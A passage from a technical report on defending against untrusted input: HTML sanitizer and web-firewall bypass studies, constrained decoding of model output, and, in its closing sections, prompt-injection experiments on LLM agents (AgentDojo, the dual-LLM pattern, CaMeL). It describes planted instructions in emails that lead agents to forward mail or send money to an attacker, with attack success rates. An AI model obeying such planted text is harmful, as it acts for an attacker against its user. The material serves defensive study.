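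Scripts got past nine of the 11 sanitizers, six of them in their default settings. A single fragment defeated four sanitizers, according to Klein's slides, also titled *Parse Me Baby One More Time*. The slides also describe how an attacker could have stolen reviewers' passwords on HotCRP, a website where many academic conferences handle submitted papers. The attacker could have set up a conference there, lured reviewers to its page, logged them out and recorded their passwords when they logged back in.

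Some sanitizers made harmless input dangerous. Of the 12 million fragments, 855,290 ran their script without any sanitizing, and another 19,843 ran it only after a sanitizer had rewritten them. In one case, the input contained an encoded image tag, which a browser would have displayed as text. The sanitizer decoded the tag while parsing and did not encode it again when writing, so the browser treated it as a real tag and ran the attached script. The serializer had violated the round-trip property from the previous section.

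Klein and Johns also compared each sanitizer's tree with the browsers' trees. Their score divides the number of end points that both trees share by the number that occur in either, so identical trees score 1. The table shows the scores for Chrome.

| Sanitizer | Similarity to Chrome's tree | Script got through in default settings? | In permissive settings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| rgrove/sanitize | 0.94 | No | Yes |
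| HtmlSanitizer | 0.90 | No | Yes |
| DOMPurify with an older parser | 0.88 | Yes | Yes |
| DOMPurify with a newer parser | 0.87 | No | Yes |
| AntiSamy | 0.58 | Yes | Yes |
| Typo3 | 0.52 | Yes | Yes |
| JSoup | 0.51 | No | Yes |
| google-caja-sanitizer | 0.50 | Yes | Not available |
| sanitize-html | 0.39 | No | No |
| sanitizer | 0.36 | Yes | Not available |
| loofah | 0.22 | No | Not available |
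| HtmlRuleSanitizer | 0.15 | Yes | Yes |

Accurate parsing did not guarantee safety. The two sanitizers that no script got past, sanitize-html and loofah, parsed the fragments quite differently from Chrome, but they were also the only two that consistently encoded text when writing the new HTML. Text they had misread therefore stayed text in the browser. Klein and Johns estimate that consistent encoding would have prevented 14 of the 16 bypasses they describe individually. This suggests that a rebuilder can make up for some parsing mistakes by encoding text consistently, although inaccurate parsing still damages harmless input.

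Firefox departed from the HTML standard when parsing fragments of a page, so following the standard exactly would not have been enough either. A sanitizer could work around this, but only by damaging the output for users of other browsers. Klein and Johns conclude that a sanitizer on a server cannot be both accurate and secure, because it has no information about which browser will parse its output or where on the page the output will appear.

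The fragments were deliberately difficult, so the counts do not measure how often sanitizers fail on ordinary posts. The permissive settings were also looser than most sites would need, though most of the bypasses needed only one or two extra allowed tags.

DOMPurify relies on a separate parser when it runs on a server. A newer version of that parser had already fixed the decoding flaw, but updating DOMPurify did not update the parser. Projects at Mozilla and Grafana Labs were therefore still using the vulnerable combination when Klein and Johns contacted them.

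### Cleaning inside the browser

Browser developers responded by moving the sanitizer into the browser. Braun (2025), who helped write the specification for this *Sanitizer API*, explains its design in *Why the Sanitizer API is just setHTML()*. With an older sanitizer, two parsers process the HTML, and only the second takes into account where on the page it will go. With the new setHTML function, the browser parses the HTML once, for the right place on the page, removes what is not allowed and inserts the resulting tree directly.

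An early design returned the cleaned HTML as text. The designers abandoned it because a developer could insert that text elsewhere on the page, where it might have a different meaning. The final function returns nothing, so the developer has no cleaned text to insert elsewhere. Like a prepared statement, it gives the executor a finished structure, with no second text to parse.

Mozilla's *Goodbye innerHTML, Hello setHTML* announced that Firefox 148 was the first browser to ship the standardized Sanitizer API. web.dev's *Safe DOM manipulation with the Sanitizer API* lists support in Chrome, Edge and Firefox but not in Safari, so websites still need another sanitizer for some visitors. Servers that send finished pages also can't use `setHTML` for this, because they have to send text.

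Cleaning inside the browser has not ended such flaws. Red Hat's *Bug 2467415 (CVE-2026-7939)* (2026) records a fault in Chrome's built-in sanitizer that let attackers inject scripts, and Google rated the fault medium severity. Searchlight Cyber's *Two Bypasses for Chrome’s Sanitizer API* (2026) appeared the same month, shortly after Chrome introduced the feature.

Bentkowski (2025) reports in *HTML spec change* that, since May 2025, the standard for writing HTML has required browsers to encode angle brackets inside attributes. This makes a second parser less likely to find a working tag in the text if it misjudges where an attribute ends. Sites can also send a *Content Security Policy*, which tells the browser which scripts it may run and can stop a script that a sanitizer missed. Klein and Johns recommend this as a second layer of defense. However, Mozilla acknowledges that too few sites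 adopted such policies, because they require major changes to existing pages.

### Web requests: firewalls that forward what they misread

A *web application firewall* checks requests to a website. It parses each request, compares the contents with patterns of known attacks and forwards the request if none match. The website's own software then parses the request again.

*WAFFLED* (Akhavani, Jabiyev and colleagues, 2025) looked for requests that firewalls and web frameworks, the libraries on which developers build websites, interpret differently. It tested five widely used firewalls in front of seven frameworks, starting with requests containing simple attacks that all the firewalls normally blocked. A program then left the attack unchanged but altered the rest of each request, such as the headers and separators. It produced 373,670 requests in three common formats: JSON, XML and multipart,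 which browsers use to upload files.

The researchers counted a bypass only if the firewall forwarded the request and the framework found the intact attack in it. Most firewalls let through requests they could not parse, so counting every forwarded request might have classed more than half of the altered requests as bypasses. Many of those would have been useless to an attacker because no framework could read them. The researchers also discarded requests with unnecessary alterations, so each remaining bypass used as few changes as possible.

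This left 1,207 bypasses, of which 557 used JSON, 351 multipart and 299 XML. Each bypass is a request that worked against a particular pair of firewall and framework, so the total is not a count of separate programming errors. The paper's summary reports bypasses across all five firewalls, but its results show none for Amazon's. Every framework accepted at least one attack that a firewall had missed.

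One bypass depended on the separator between the parts of a multipart request. The sender specifies this separator in a header, and an old Internet standard allows it to be split into several pieces. The header in this attack gave one separator, followed by the pieces of another. The firewall used the first separator and found only harmless text. The framework joined the pieces, used the result as the separator and processed the attack. Both programs followed a recognizable rule, but the firewall had checked a part of the request that the framework ignored.

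Attackers can sometimes choose the format as well. Akhavani and colleagues tested password-reset pages on about half of a set of 100 popular websites, after excluding the rest for practical reasons. They sent ordinary form requests again in the multipart format, without any attack, and more than 90 percent of the tested sites accepted both formats. The sample was small and covered only one type of page, but it suggests that a site may be exposed to flaws in a format its developers never meant to use.

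As a remedy, the researchers built HTTP-Normalizer, which rebuilds multipart requests before they reach the firewall. Its parser is derived from the grammar in the Internet standards. The parsed structure cannot represent outdated or optional features, and a serializer writes a new request from it. The normalizer rejects any request it cannot parse.

The researchers tested the normalizer on 63 of the multipart bypasses, chosen from all 12 types they had found. It rejected 55 and rewrote the other eight into requests that Cloudflare's firewall could parse correctly, and the firewall then blocked all eight. The normalizer also accepted every valid request in a collection from three software projects. Most of the protection therefore came from strict parsing, which a checker could also do. The researchers cite Amazon's result as further evidence that a firewall with a strict parser can prevent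 these attacks without a normalizer.

Akhavani and colleagues did not generate new attacks against the normalizer. They argue this was unnecessary because the firewall would block any request not among the known bypasses. This argument assumes that their search found every bypass and that rewriting never creates a new one. The experience with HTML sanitizers is a reason to test the second assumption. The normalizer was a prototype for a single format, so its results are not direct evidence about the JSON and XML bypasses.

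The vendors acknowledged the flaws. Cloudflare said it was working on a fix, and Microsoft was already replacing the affected rule set. All the tests used default settings. The researchers note that strict parsing is harder to introduce because vendors have to keep customers' older software working.

### Documents: converting, cleaning and modeling

Office documents and PDF files can contain scripts and other active content, and even a file without any may exploit a fault in the program that opens it. *Content disarm and reconstruction* software takes every file apart, keeps only permitted content and builds a new file, without trying to recognize which files are malicious.

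The software that takes the document apart is also exposed to attack. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) addresses this with a pattern often called transform and verify. One component converts the complex document into a much simpler format, and a separate component checks the simple version before it enters the protected network. An attacker who takes over the first component can still send only what the second accepts. Because the second component only parses a simple format, its developers can keep it small and test it thoroughly. The pattern combines the two approaches by rebuilding the document and then checking the result.

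GCSB's *Content Filtering* (2025), part of the security manual that New Zealand's electronic intelligence agency publishes for government bodies, distinguishes three methods:

- **Validation** blocks content that does not match an approved format, such as letters in a numeric field.
- **Conversion** turns a file into another format, for example a presentation into a series of images or a PDF into plain text.
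- **Sanitization** removes dangerous parts, such as scripts in a PDF, and leaves the rest as intact as possible.

The manual describes sanitization as less secure than conversion and recommends it when conversion is unsuitable. Conversion often destroys or disrupts an attack because it separates a document's content from the original format. For instance, an image of a slide cannot contain the presentation's scripts. But readers can no longer edit the slide, and a spreadsheet converted to a plain table loses its formulas.

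Even so, validation is the stricter requirement. For systems classified Confidential or higher, the manual says that agencies must validate all data that passes through a filter, but only that they should convert it. It gives reasons for these rules but no test results, so its ranking is expert judgment.

According to the manual, XML does not benefit from conversion, and agencies should validate it against a strictly defined schema. The manual does not explain why, but a likely reason is that XML often holds structured data with little formatting to remove. JSON tool calls are similar, so converting them to another format would add little protection by itself.

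Rebuilding also conflicts with digital signatures, which show that nobody has changed a file. The manual tells agencies to verify signatures before letting content through. Once a filter rebuilds a file, the original signature no longer matches, so the recipient has to trust the filter or accept a new signature from it.

Compressed files pose another danger to any filter that unpacks them. Poll mentions a 42-kilobyte file that expands to 4.3 gigabytes, enough to overwhelm some programs. Filters unpack files so that attackers can't hide malicious content in them, so this attack exploits a security measure. GCSB recommends limiting the memory and processing time available for unpacking, and blocking any file that exceeds the limits.

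The US defense research agency DARPA studied document security in its SafeDocs program. *Best Practices for Secure Data Intake, Data Modeling, and Data Design*, Bratus's published advice from the program, recommends against "input sanitization" for systems that need high assurance. The term here means searching a message for known dangerous sequences and changing them, which is cruder than an HTML sanitizer that parses the whole text. Bratus argues that the validity of a complex message usually depends on the whole message, so local repairs can miss an attack or create one. Poll describes a program that deleted character sequences used to reach forbidden folders, but the characters on either side of the deleted text then joined to form the same sequence again.

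Like Sassaman and colleagues, Bratus recommends generating the parser from a machine-readable description of the data, here called a model. The model should describe every field down to the bit, as well as the relationships between fields. For example, a field cannot be longer than the field that contains it. Specifications often list field sizes and types in machine-readable form but explain such relationships only in English. Programmers then leave checking them to the application's own code, which leads to the shotgun parsing described earlier.

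SafeDocs produced several tools for writing such models and generating parsers. The WAFFLED experiment is not fully independent support for the same advice, because HTTP-Normalizer follows much of it and Bratus was also one of the WAFFLED researchers.

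## Experiments on forcing model output into a fixed format

Constrained decoding restricts the model's output to a format while the model is still writing, whereas sanitizers, firewalls and document filters work on finished text. Developers can use it with either approach, to make a complete artifact easier to check or to limit the model to a short description from which trusted code rebuilds the artifact. Most experiments have measured how often the output fits the format, how fast the model writes it and whether the answers get worse, rather than whether the resulting actions are safe.

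### How constrained decoding works

A language model writes one *token* at a time, usually a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. Constrained decoding adds a program, often called a grammar engine, that intervenes before the pick. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, describe a loop that most engines share:

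1. The engine compiles the schema or grammar into a form it can search quickly. Some engines do most of this work in advance, others during generation.
2. A parser processes the text so far and updates its state, which records what may come next.
3. The engine blocks every token that could no longer lead to a legal output.
4. It rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.
5. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and returns to step 2, until it picks the token that marks the end.

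Suppose a schema requires an amount to consist of digits, a point and two more digits, and the model has written "1". For the next character, the model gives a comma a probability of 0.6, a point 0.3 and another digit 0.1. The engine blocks the comma and divides the other two probabilities by their sum, 0.4, so the point now has a probability of 0.75 and the digit 0.25.

The third step is difficult because tokens do not correspond one-to-one with the symbols of a grammar. A single token may contain a closing quotation mark and the comma after it, or only the first half of a keyword. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) speeds up this step by analyzing the model's vocabulary and the grammar's symbols together in advance. An engine that handles the mismatch badly can also push the model to split words into tokens in unusual ways. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) reports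 that this can significantly lower accuracy.

The engine needs the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) notes that services such as OpenAI's did not reveal them, so outside developers could use the method only on models they ran themselves. Providers then began to offer the method as a feature. With JSON mode, OpenAI promised only that the output would be valid JSON. In August 2024 it added structured outputs, for which the developer supplies a schema and OpenAI promises output that fits it.

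### What the guarantee covers

The output has the required form if the engine implements the grammar correctly and the model finishes writing. But an engine may fail to enforce part of a schema, and a length limit may cut the output off before it is complete.

Enforcing a format does not guarantee that the values are correct. Geng and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a model is about to answer a math problem with "89,000". The engine blocks the comma, and the model, forced to write the number in an unfamiliar way, produces "890000" instead of "89000". The output is a valid number but ten times too large. A checker that sees only the finished text cannot tell that the engine intervened.

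A correct form also doesn't make an action permissible, since the refund to the wrong customer would fit the schema. When the schema allows any string in a field, such as one for an SQL query, the engine places almost no limit on what the string contains.

Finally, the guarantee applies to the text as the model generates it, and programs that later pass the call along can still change it. A tool server also cannot check whether an engine was active when the model wrote a call, so it still has to parse and validate the call as untrusted input.

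### How blocking changes what the model chooses

Blocking tokens one at a time can also change which of several legal outputs the model produces. Suppose a model starts with token A 90% of the time and token B 10% of the time. Without blocking, it reaches a legal ending 1% of the time after A and 90% of the time after B. About 91% of the legal outputs it produces without blocking therefore start with B, but with blocking, 90% start with A.

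| First token | Model's probability | Chance of a legal ending | Product | Share of the model's legal outputs | Share with step-by-step blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 9% | 90% |
| B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 91% | 10% |

If developers let the model write freely and discarded every illegal output, 91% of the remaining outputs would start with B, but they would have to generate about ten outputs for each one they kept. Step-by-step blocking discards no outputs, but 90% of them start with A, because A can still lead to a legal ending. After A, blocking forces the model into an ending to which the model gave a very low probability.

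Forcing an agent's output into a fixed format may change what the agent does as well as what it writes. Suppose a schema lets an agent either start a refund or pass the case to a person. Without the schema, the model would make the refund conditional on the customer returning the parcel. The schema has no field for conditions, so the engine blocks the condition and the agent requests an unconditional refund. Adding a valid "none of these" option to the schema would reduce this risk.

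Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the effect on a real model in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*. They asked Mixtral, an open model, for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1, and it produced one about 90% of the time. They then imposed a grammar that allowed only 00000 or a five-digit string starting with 1. Only 30% of the outputs then ended in 1, because whenever the model began with 0, the grammar allowed only 00000.

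Their aim, which they call *grammar-aligned decoding*, is to produce legal outputs in the same proportions as the model would. This requires picking each next token *t* after the text *s* with a probability proportional to

*P(t | s) × c(s, t)*.

Here *P(t | s)* is the model's probability for the token, and *c(s, t)* is the chance that the model, writing freely after that token, would end with a legal output. Ordinary blocking in effect sets *c* to 1 whenever any legal ending exists, however unlikely. Calculating *c* exactly is impractical because it requires adding up the probabilities of all possible continuations.

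Park and colleagues therefore estimate *c* from earlier outputs. Their algorithm, ASAp, starts with ordinary blocking and records how much probability the blocked tokens had. In the example with A and B, if one more token decides whether the output is legal, the algorithm lowers its estimate for A from 1 to 0.01 after a first output that starts with A. The weights are then 0.009 for A and 0.1 for B, so the next output starts with B about 92% of the time. Once the algorithm has also tried B, it reaches the correct 91%.

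ASAp's estimates provably approach the true values as the number of outputs grows, but on real tasks this was often slow. Mistral-7B generated 2,000 outputs with ASAp and 2,000 with ordinary blocking for each of 30 small programming problems and six sentences to parse. On most problems, ASAp moved toward the model's own proportions, while ordinary blocking did not. On some, ASAp had barely improved after 2,000 outputs.

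ASAp's effect on correctness was mixed. In one programming problem, ASAp produced 1,588 correct outputs and ordinary blocking produced 12. In another, ASAp produced 69 and blocking produced 363. ASAp had converged slowly on that second problem, and blocking happened to favor the most likely output. Even a perfect correction only restores the model's own probabilities, so it helps most when the model can already solve the problem.

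### Cheaper corrections

*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) calls ASAp impractical because an agent that has to write one call cannot generate thousands of practice outputs first. It proposes a different sampling method. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues, 2024) accepts some distortion in return for speed.

In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) report the most practical result so far. They train a small predictor once for each grammar, using 1,000 outputs that the model wrote without constraints. The predictor uses the parser's current state and a candidate token to estimate the chance that the output will end up legal, which is the *c* in the formula. The engine still blocks illegal tokens, so the output is guaranteed to have the correct form.

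On 14 small grammars for logic expressions, the distribution of outputs was four to five times closer to the model's own than with blocking alone, by a standard distance measure. The simplest version that used the parser's state took 2.5 seconds per output, compared with 3.0 for blocking alone and 16.6 for ASAp. Özgü and colleagues suggest that it was faster than blocking alone because it avoided long detours that the grammar would otherwise have forced. In a separate test with a full SQL grammar, ASAp took about 84 minutes for a single query.

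The evidence for SQL is thin, though. The test covered just four queries, and plain blocking was still the most faithful method on the only one that joined two tables. The experiment also measured faithfulness to the model, not whether the queries were correct.

Two other proposals prepare the model for the constraint instead of correcting its probabilities. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) shows that the distortion adds up when legal tokens have little probability at many steps, and proposes that the model first write a draft, which then conditions the constrained output. *GrammarRL* (2026) blocks illegal tokens during training as well and rewards complete outputs, so that the model can learn to choose well within the grammar.

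### Coverage and speed

A schema gives no protection if the engine cannot enforce it. Geng and colleagues collected 9,558 real JSON schemas, from short function definitions to configuration files with hundreds of fields. They tested four open engines and the built-in features of OpenAI and Google's Gemini. For each schema, they recorded whether the engine accepted it and whether the one output they then generated passed an independent validator.

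The table shows the results for function calls and for a collection of hard schemas with 100 to 500 fields each.

| Engine | Function calls: valid output | Hard schemas: valid output | Hard schemas: valid output among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 13% | 13% |
| Guidance | 96% | 41% | 69% |
| llama.cpp | 95% | 39% | 63% |
| XGrammar | 93% | 28% | 41% |
| Outlines | 95% | 3% | 6% |
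| OpenAI | 89% | 9% | 100% |
| Gemini | 86% | Not reported | Not reported |

The open engines ran with a very small model, so their figures cannot be compared directly with the two companies' figures. Outlines often timed out because the test allowed 40 seconds for compiling and 40 for writing. The benchmark's code is part of the Guidance project, whose engine performed best.

OpenAI's engine rejected most of the hard schemas but produced valid output for every one it accepted. For a security check, rejecting a schema is better than accepting it and silently ignoring one of its rules, because the developer learns that the engine doesn't support the schema instead of relying on a rule that isn't enforced.

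Geng and colleagues tested how well engines enforce schemas, using the official JSON Schema test suite, which has 45 categories. XGrammar failed to compile a schema in only three categories, but in 38 it allowed at least one output that the schema forbids. Guidance failed to compile a schema in 25 categories and allowed a forbidden output in one. A developer who uses an engine as permissive as XGrammar still needs to validate its output.

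Speed varied just as much. On one graphics processor, a model with 8 billion parameters took about 16 milliseconds per token without constraints. With llama.cpp it took 27 to 30 milliseconds, and with Outlines 30 to 47, after several seconds of compiling. Guidance took only 6 to 9 milliseconds, because it fills in text without running the model where the schema allows only one possibility, such as the name of a required field.

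These measurements date from January 2025. The engines have changed since then, but the mismatch between schemas and engines remains. Since July 2026, the Model Context Protocol has allowed tool schemas to use the full vocabulary of the current JSON Schema standard, including conditions. Caldeira wrote a month later that some engines can enforce these rules during generation where they support them. The structured-generation software company .txt complained in the title of a February 2026 blog post that inference providers ignore the logic in their customers' schemas.

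### Whether fixed formats harm reasoning

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) published the best-known warning against fixed formats, *Let Me Speak Freely?*. They gave five models reasoning and classification tasks and compared free text with several ways of obtaining JSON, XML or YAML. They averaged results over nine versions of each prompt to reduce the influence of wording. On school math problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 76% in free text but only 49% when told to answer in JSON with a particular schema. Almost all of its JSON answers parsed, so broken syntax does not explain the drop.

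Part of the loss came from the order of the fields. In one reasoning task, GPT-3.5 Turbo's JSON mode always put the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so the model answered before it reasoned. In classification tasks, where the model only had to pick a label, JSON mode often matched or beat free text. OpenAI's structured outputs, which Tam and colleagues tested on GPT-4o mini, did better than JSON mode. Structured outputs scored 92% on the math problems, against 95% for free text, and beat free text on one of the other two reasoning tasks.

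Kurt disputed these results in *Say What You Mean*, which .txt published in November 2024. According to Geng and colleagues, Kurt blamed poor prompts, missing context and badly designed schemas. Geng and colleagues then used Kurt's prompts to test Llama 3.1 8B on three reasoning tasks. With each of the four open engines, the model was as accurate as it was without constraints or slightly more so, by up to about four percentage points. Both .txt and the Guidance developers have an interest in this outcome, but the experiment shows that constraints need not reduce accuracy.

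Neither side had separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of blocking tokens. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) did so by running the same prompts with and without blocking. Across six open models, asking for a format lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and blocking lowered it by another 1.6 points. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a significant effect, 36 showed it without blocking. Better sampling methods like those described above could therefore recover only a small part of the loss.

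Three of the four commercial models tested lost little or no accuracy when a prompt asked for a format, but one of the three still did badly when the engine enforced certain formats. When OpenAI's interface forced GPT-5.4 nano to write XML, its accuracy on competition math fell by 59 points, whereas forcing JSON did no harm. A format that works well with one model and engine may therefore work badly with another combination.

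*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) argues that the accuracy lost to a fixed format depends on how close a task is to the limit of a model's ability. Fan's JSON prompt was long and asked for fields such as known values, approach and verified steps. On hard math problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89% with or without this prompt, but Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 89% to 53% with it. Haiku still scored 81% when Fan asked for the same information in ordinary prose, so the length of the instructions was not the main cause.

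Lee and colleagues had found no loss for the same Haiku model. The demands of Fan's schema probably explain much of the difference, since many of Haiku's answers hit the length limit before they were complete. But GPT-4o mini lost 28 points even with a length limit four times as high. Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger model, also dropped from 96% to 91% on competition problems, a difference of seven answers out of 133.

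The studies support the same remedy of letting the model reason in free text before it writes the structured output. In Fan's test, this raised Haiku's score from 54% to 82%, close to the 89% it reached without JSON. But when GPT-4o mini had to answer with a tool call, it wrote the arguments without any visible reasoning, and its score fell from 60% to 10%.

This advice applies to both checking and rebuilding, because neither needs the reasoning to be in the artifact. Fan also found that the loss grows with the complexity of the schema. This may favor rebuilding, since a short form with an action and an amount has a simpler schema than a complete artifact. None of these experiments directly compared checking with rebuilding.

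### Constraining the types in a program

A grammar can ensure that a program has correct punctuation and nesting, but many programs with correct syntax do not compile. For example, a program may add a customer's name to a price or call a function that does not exist. A context-free grammar cannot express whether a name is legal, because that depends on what the program declared earlier.

*Type-constrained code generation* (Mündler et al., 2025) extends the blocking to type errors. The engine tracks the variables in scope and the type of value each expression must have. If the program needs a number, the engine allows the name of a text variable only if the model can still turn it into a number, for instance by taking the text's length. To check this, the engine has to search for possible completions instead of just looking up a parser state.

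The benefit of constraining output depends on the model and the constraint. Earlier researchers mostly saw constraints as a way to compensate for the weaknesses of small models. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) finds that constraints do help a 2-billion-parameter model more than a 32-billion-parameter one, but only if the constraint matches the target code well.

Correct types rule out more mistakes than correct syntax does, but you can tell little about what a program does from its types. For example, a function that refunds twice the price has the same type as one that refunds the price.

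### Enforcing the order of calls

Some rules concern a sequence of actions. A shop may require its agent to identify a customer before opening an order, and a schema for a single call cannot express this. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system for enforcing such rules while the model generates a call.

Developers write the rules in a small language with words such as "before" and "after". The rules can also refer to the shop's records, for example to compare the identified customer with the owner of the order. The system then handles each call as follows:

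1. The model writes the name of a tool and its arguments, and the system checks the type of each argument as it arrives.
2. Once the call is complete, the system looks up the records that the rules mention.
3. It translates the rules, the earlier calls and the new call into logical formulas. A *solver*, a program that decides whether formulas can all be true together, then tests whether the new call could be part of a permitted sequence.
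4. If so, the call goes ahead. If not, the system discards the call, returns to an earlier point in the text and has the model write another.
5. After a set number of failures, it reports an error to the model instead of making a call.

This method is a form of checking, because the solver evaluates a finished call, and a call that passes runs as the model wrote it. Control over generation only makes retrying more efficient. Providers of commercial models do not reveal the probabilities needed for this control, so with those models the system has to resend the whole prompt after each rejected call.

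Kamath and colleagues tested it on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays the customer. *Conformance* is the share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule, and *success* is the share in which it broke no rule and also completed the task.

| Model and setting | Conformance without | Conformance with | Success without | Success with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
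| Qwen3-32B, retail | 38% | 100% | 26% | 53% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35% | 100% | 17% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93% | 100% | 77% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70% | 100% | 42% | 44% |
| GPT-5, retail | 92% | 100% | 71% | 74% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71% | 100% | 38% | 43% |

They also wrote 17 retail and 17 airline tasks in which the customer wanted something forbidden. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out 29% of the harmful retail requests without the system and none with it.

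With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took 480 seconds on average instead of 333, or 44% longer, while memory use rose only slightly. Kamath and colleagues also used the smaller Qwen3-8B to compare going back within the text with sending the prompt again. Conformance was 100% either way, so the safety came from the check. On retail tasks, going back reduced the average output from 600 tokens to 359 and raised the success rate from 37% to 42%.

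The design should produce a score of 100%, since the system rejects every call that breaks one of its rules. Kamath and colleagues proved this property, but the proof assumes that no other process changes the records while the system runs. The system also cannot make the agent act. If a rule requires the agent to close every file it opens, the system can only report an error when the agent stops before doing so.

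The rules may also be wrong. The shop's policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. Kamath and colleagues' formula for this policy compares the payment method with the order's records, but for gift cards it tests only whether the method's name contains "gift_card". Another rule or the refund tool has to check that the card exists and belongs to the customer.

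## Experiments on agents exposed to prompt injection

A tool call can pass every format check and still serve an attacker. If a message in a user's inbox contains an instruction to forward all the user's email to a stranger and the agent obeys, the call doesn't show that the instruction came from the message rather than the user.

The model cannot reliably tell instructions from data because it receives the user's request and the email as text, with no formal way to separate the two (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, *AgentDojo*, 2024). Researchers have therefore tried to enforce the separation in the software around the model. Some designs build every action from a plan that the model writes before it reads any outside text, which is a form of rebuilding. Others let the model propose tool calls freely and check each one against a list of permissions.

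### The AgentDojo benchmark

Most experiments in this area use AgentDojo or a variant of it. The benchmark simulates an office workspace with email and files, the chat program Slack, a travel agency and a bank. For each setting, Debenedetti and colleagues wrote tasks for a user and goals for an attacker, then paired every task with every goal. The bank has 16 user tasks and nine attacker goals, making 144 pairs. In one pair, the user wants to pay a bill saved in a file, and the attacker wants the agent to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account.

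The original version has 97 user tasks and 629 pairs. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts more than 900 pairs, so results from different versions are not directly comparable.

The attacker's instructions appear where an outsider could plausibly write, such as in an email or on a web page. After each run, ordinary code inspects the simulated accounts and files to determine what the agent did. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge, because a planted instruction might fool the judge too. They report three measures:

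- *Benign utility* is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack.
- *Utility under attack* is the share of pairs in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects.
- *Attack success rate* is the share of pairs in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

In 2024, a standard planted message succeeded against GPT-4o in about 48% of pairs of a user task and an attack. One defense had the model choose the tools it needed before it read any outside text, and disabled the rest. This reduced attack success to 7.5%, because many user tasks only require reading, while most attacks require sending or changing something. But in 17% of the pairs, the tools needed for the user's task were also enough to carry out the attack. The defense also fails when the agent has to read something before it can know which tools it needs.

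The standard message is a weak test of newer models. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that it succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time without any defense, so almost any defense added to that model would appear to work. *AutoDojo* and the earlier studies cited in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) show that defenses that detect malicious text often do well against fixed attacks but fail when attackers adapt. The designs below instead limit what the agent can do after an attack has fooled a model.

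### Two models, one of them isolated

The programmer Simon Willison (2023) proposed an early design of this kind in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. A *privileged* model has tools but never reads outside text, and a *quarantined* model reads outside text but has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes messages between them. A request to summarize the latest email proceeds as follows:

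1. The controller gives the user's request to the privileged model, which asks for the latest email.
2. The controller fetches the email and stores it in a variable. It tells the privileged model only the variable's name.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of that variable. The controller gives the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the summary in a second variable.
4. The privileged model tells the controller to display the second variable to the user.

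A planted instruction can corrupt the quarantined model's summary, but it cannot make that model send an email. Willison lets the controller pass the quarantined model's answer to the privileged model only if the controller has verified that the answer is one of a fixed set of categories.

Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and it fails if a single programming mistake leaks outside text to the privileged model. It also doesn't protect users who paste an attacker's text into their own requests.

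### Six design patterns

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) includes this idea among six patterns. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any harmful action.

| Pattern | How it limits untrusted text | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from fixed actions and never reads their results | A support agent sends a link to the customer's last order |
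| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any results | Read today's calendar, then email it to the boss |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Decide whether a file is an invoice, yes or no |
| Dual model | The planning model handles outside text only through variables | Pass on an address without reading it |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program before any outside text arrives | A program reads the calendar, has another model format it and emails it |
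| Context minimization | The software deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | A customer cannot talk a sales agent into a discount |

The action selector, which works like the stored plans in the refund example, gives the strongest isolation. Planning and code patterns are more flexible but give an attacker more opportunities. In the calendar example, a planted instruction cannot change the recipient or add a second email, but it can rewrite the schedule sent to the boss.

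Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to be able to offer reliable guarantees with the current kind of language model. They recommend building agents for narrower purposes and illustrate the patterns with ten case studies, including a booking assistant and a résumé screener.

### CaMeL, step by step

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind described a gap in the dual-model pattern. Suppose the user wants to send a document to Bob, whose address is in meeting notes. A planted instruction in the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. The privileged model then has the document sent there without reading the address.

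Their system, CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"), closes this gap by recording where each value came from. Willison (2025) explains it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. In one example, the user asks the agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting:

1. A planning model reads only the user's request. It writes a short program in a restricted version of Python that fetches the email, extracts Bob's address and sends a reminder to that address.
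2. CaMeL's *interpreter*, the software that executes the program, fetches the email and records that its text comes from an untrusted source.
3. The interpreter gives the email to an isolated model without tools. The program requires an answer of the type "email address", so a paragraph of new instructions would not qualify.
4. The interpreter stores the address and records that it came from the email.
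5. Before sending anything, the interpreter applies the policy for the email tool. If the user's policies list the address as trusted, the reminder goes out. Otherwise, the interpreter can ask the user for approval.

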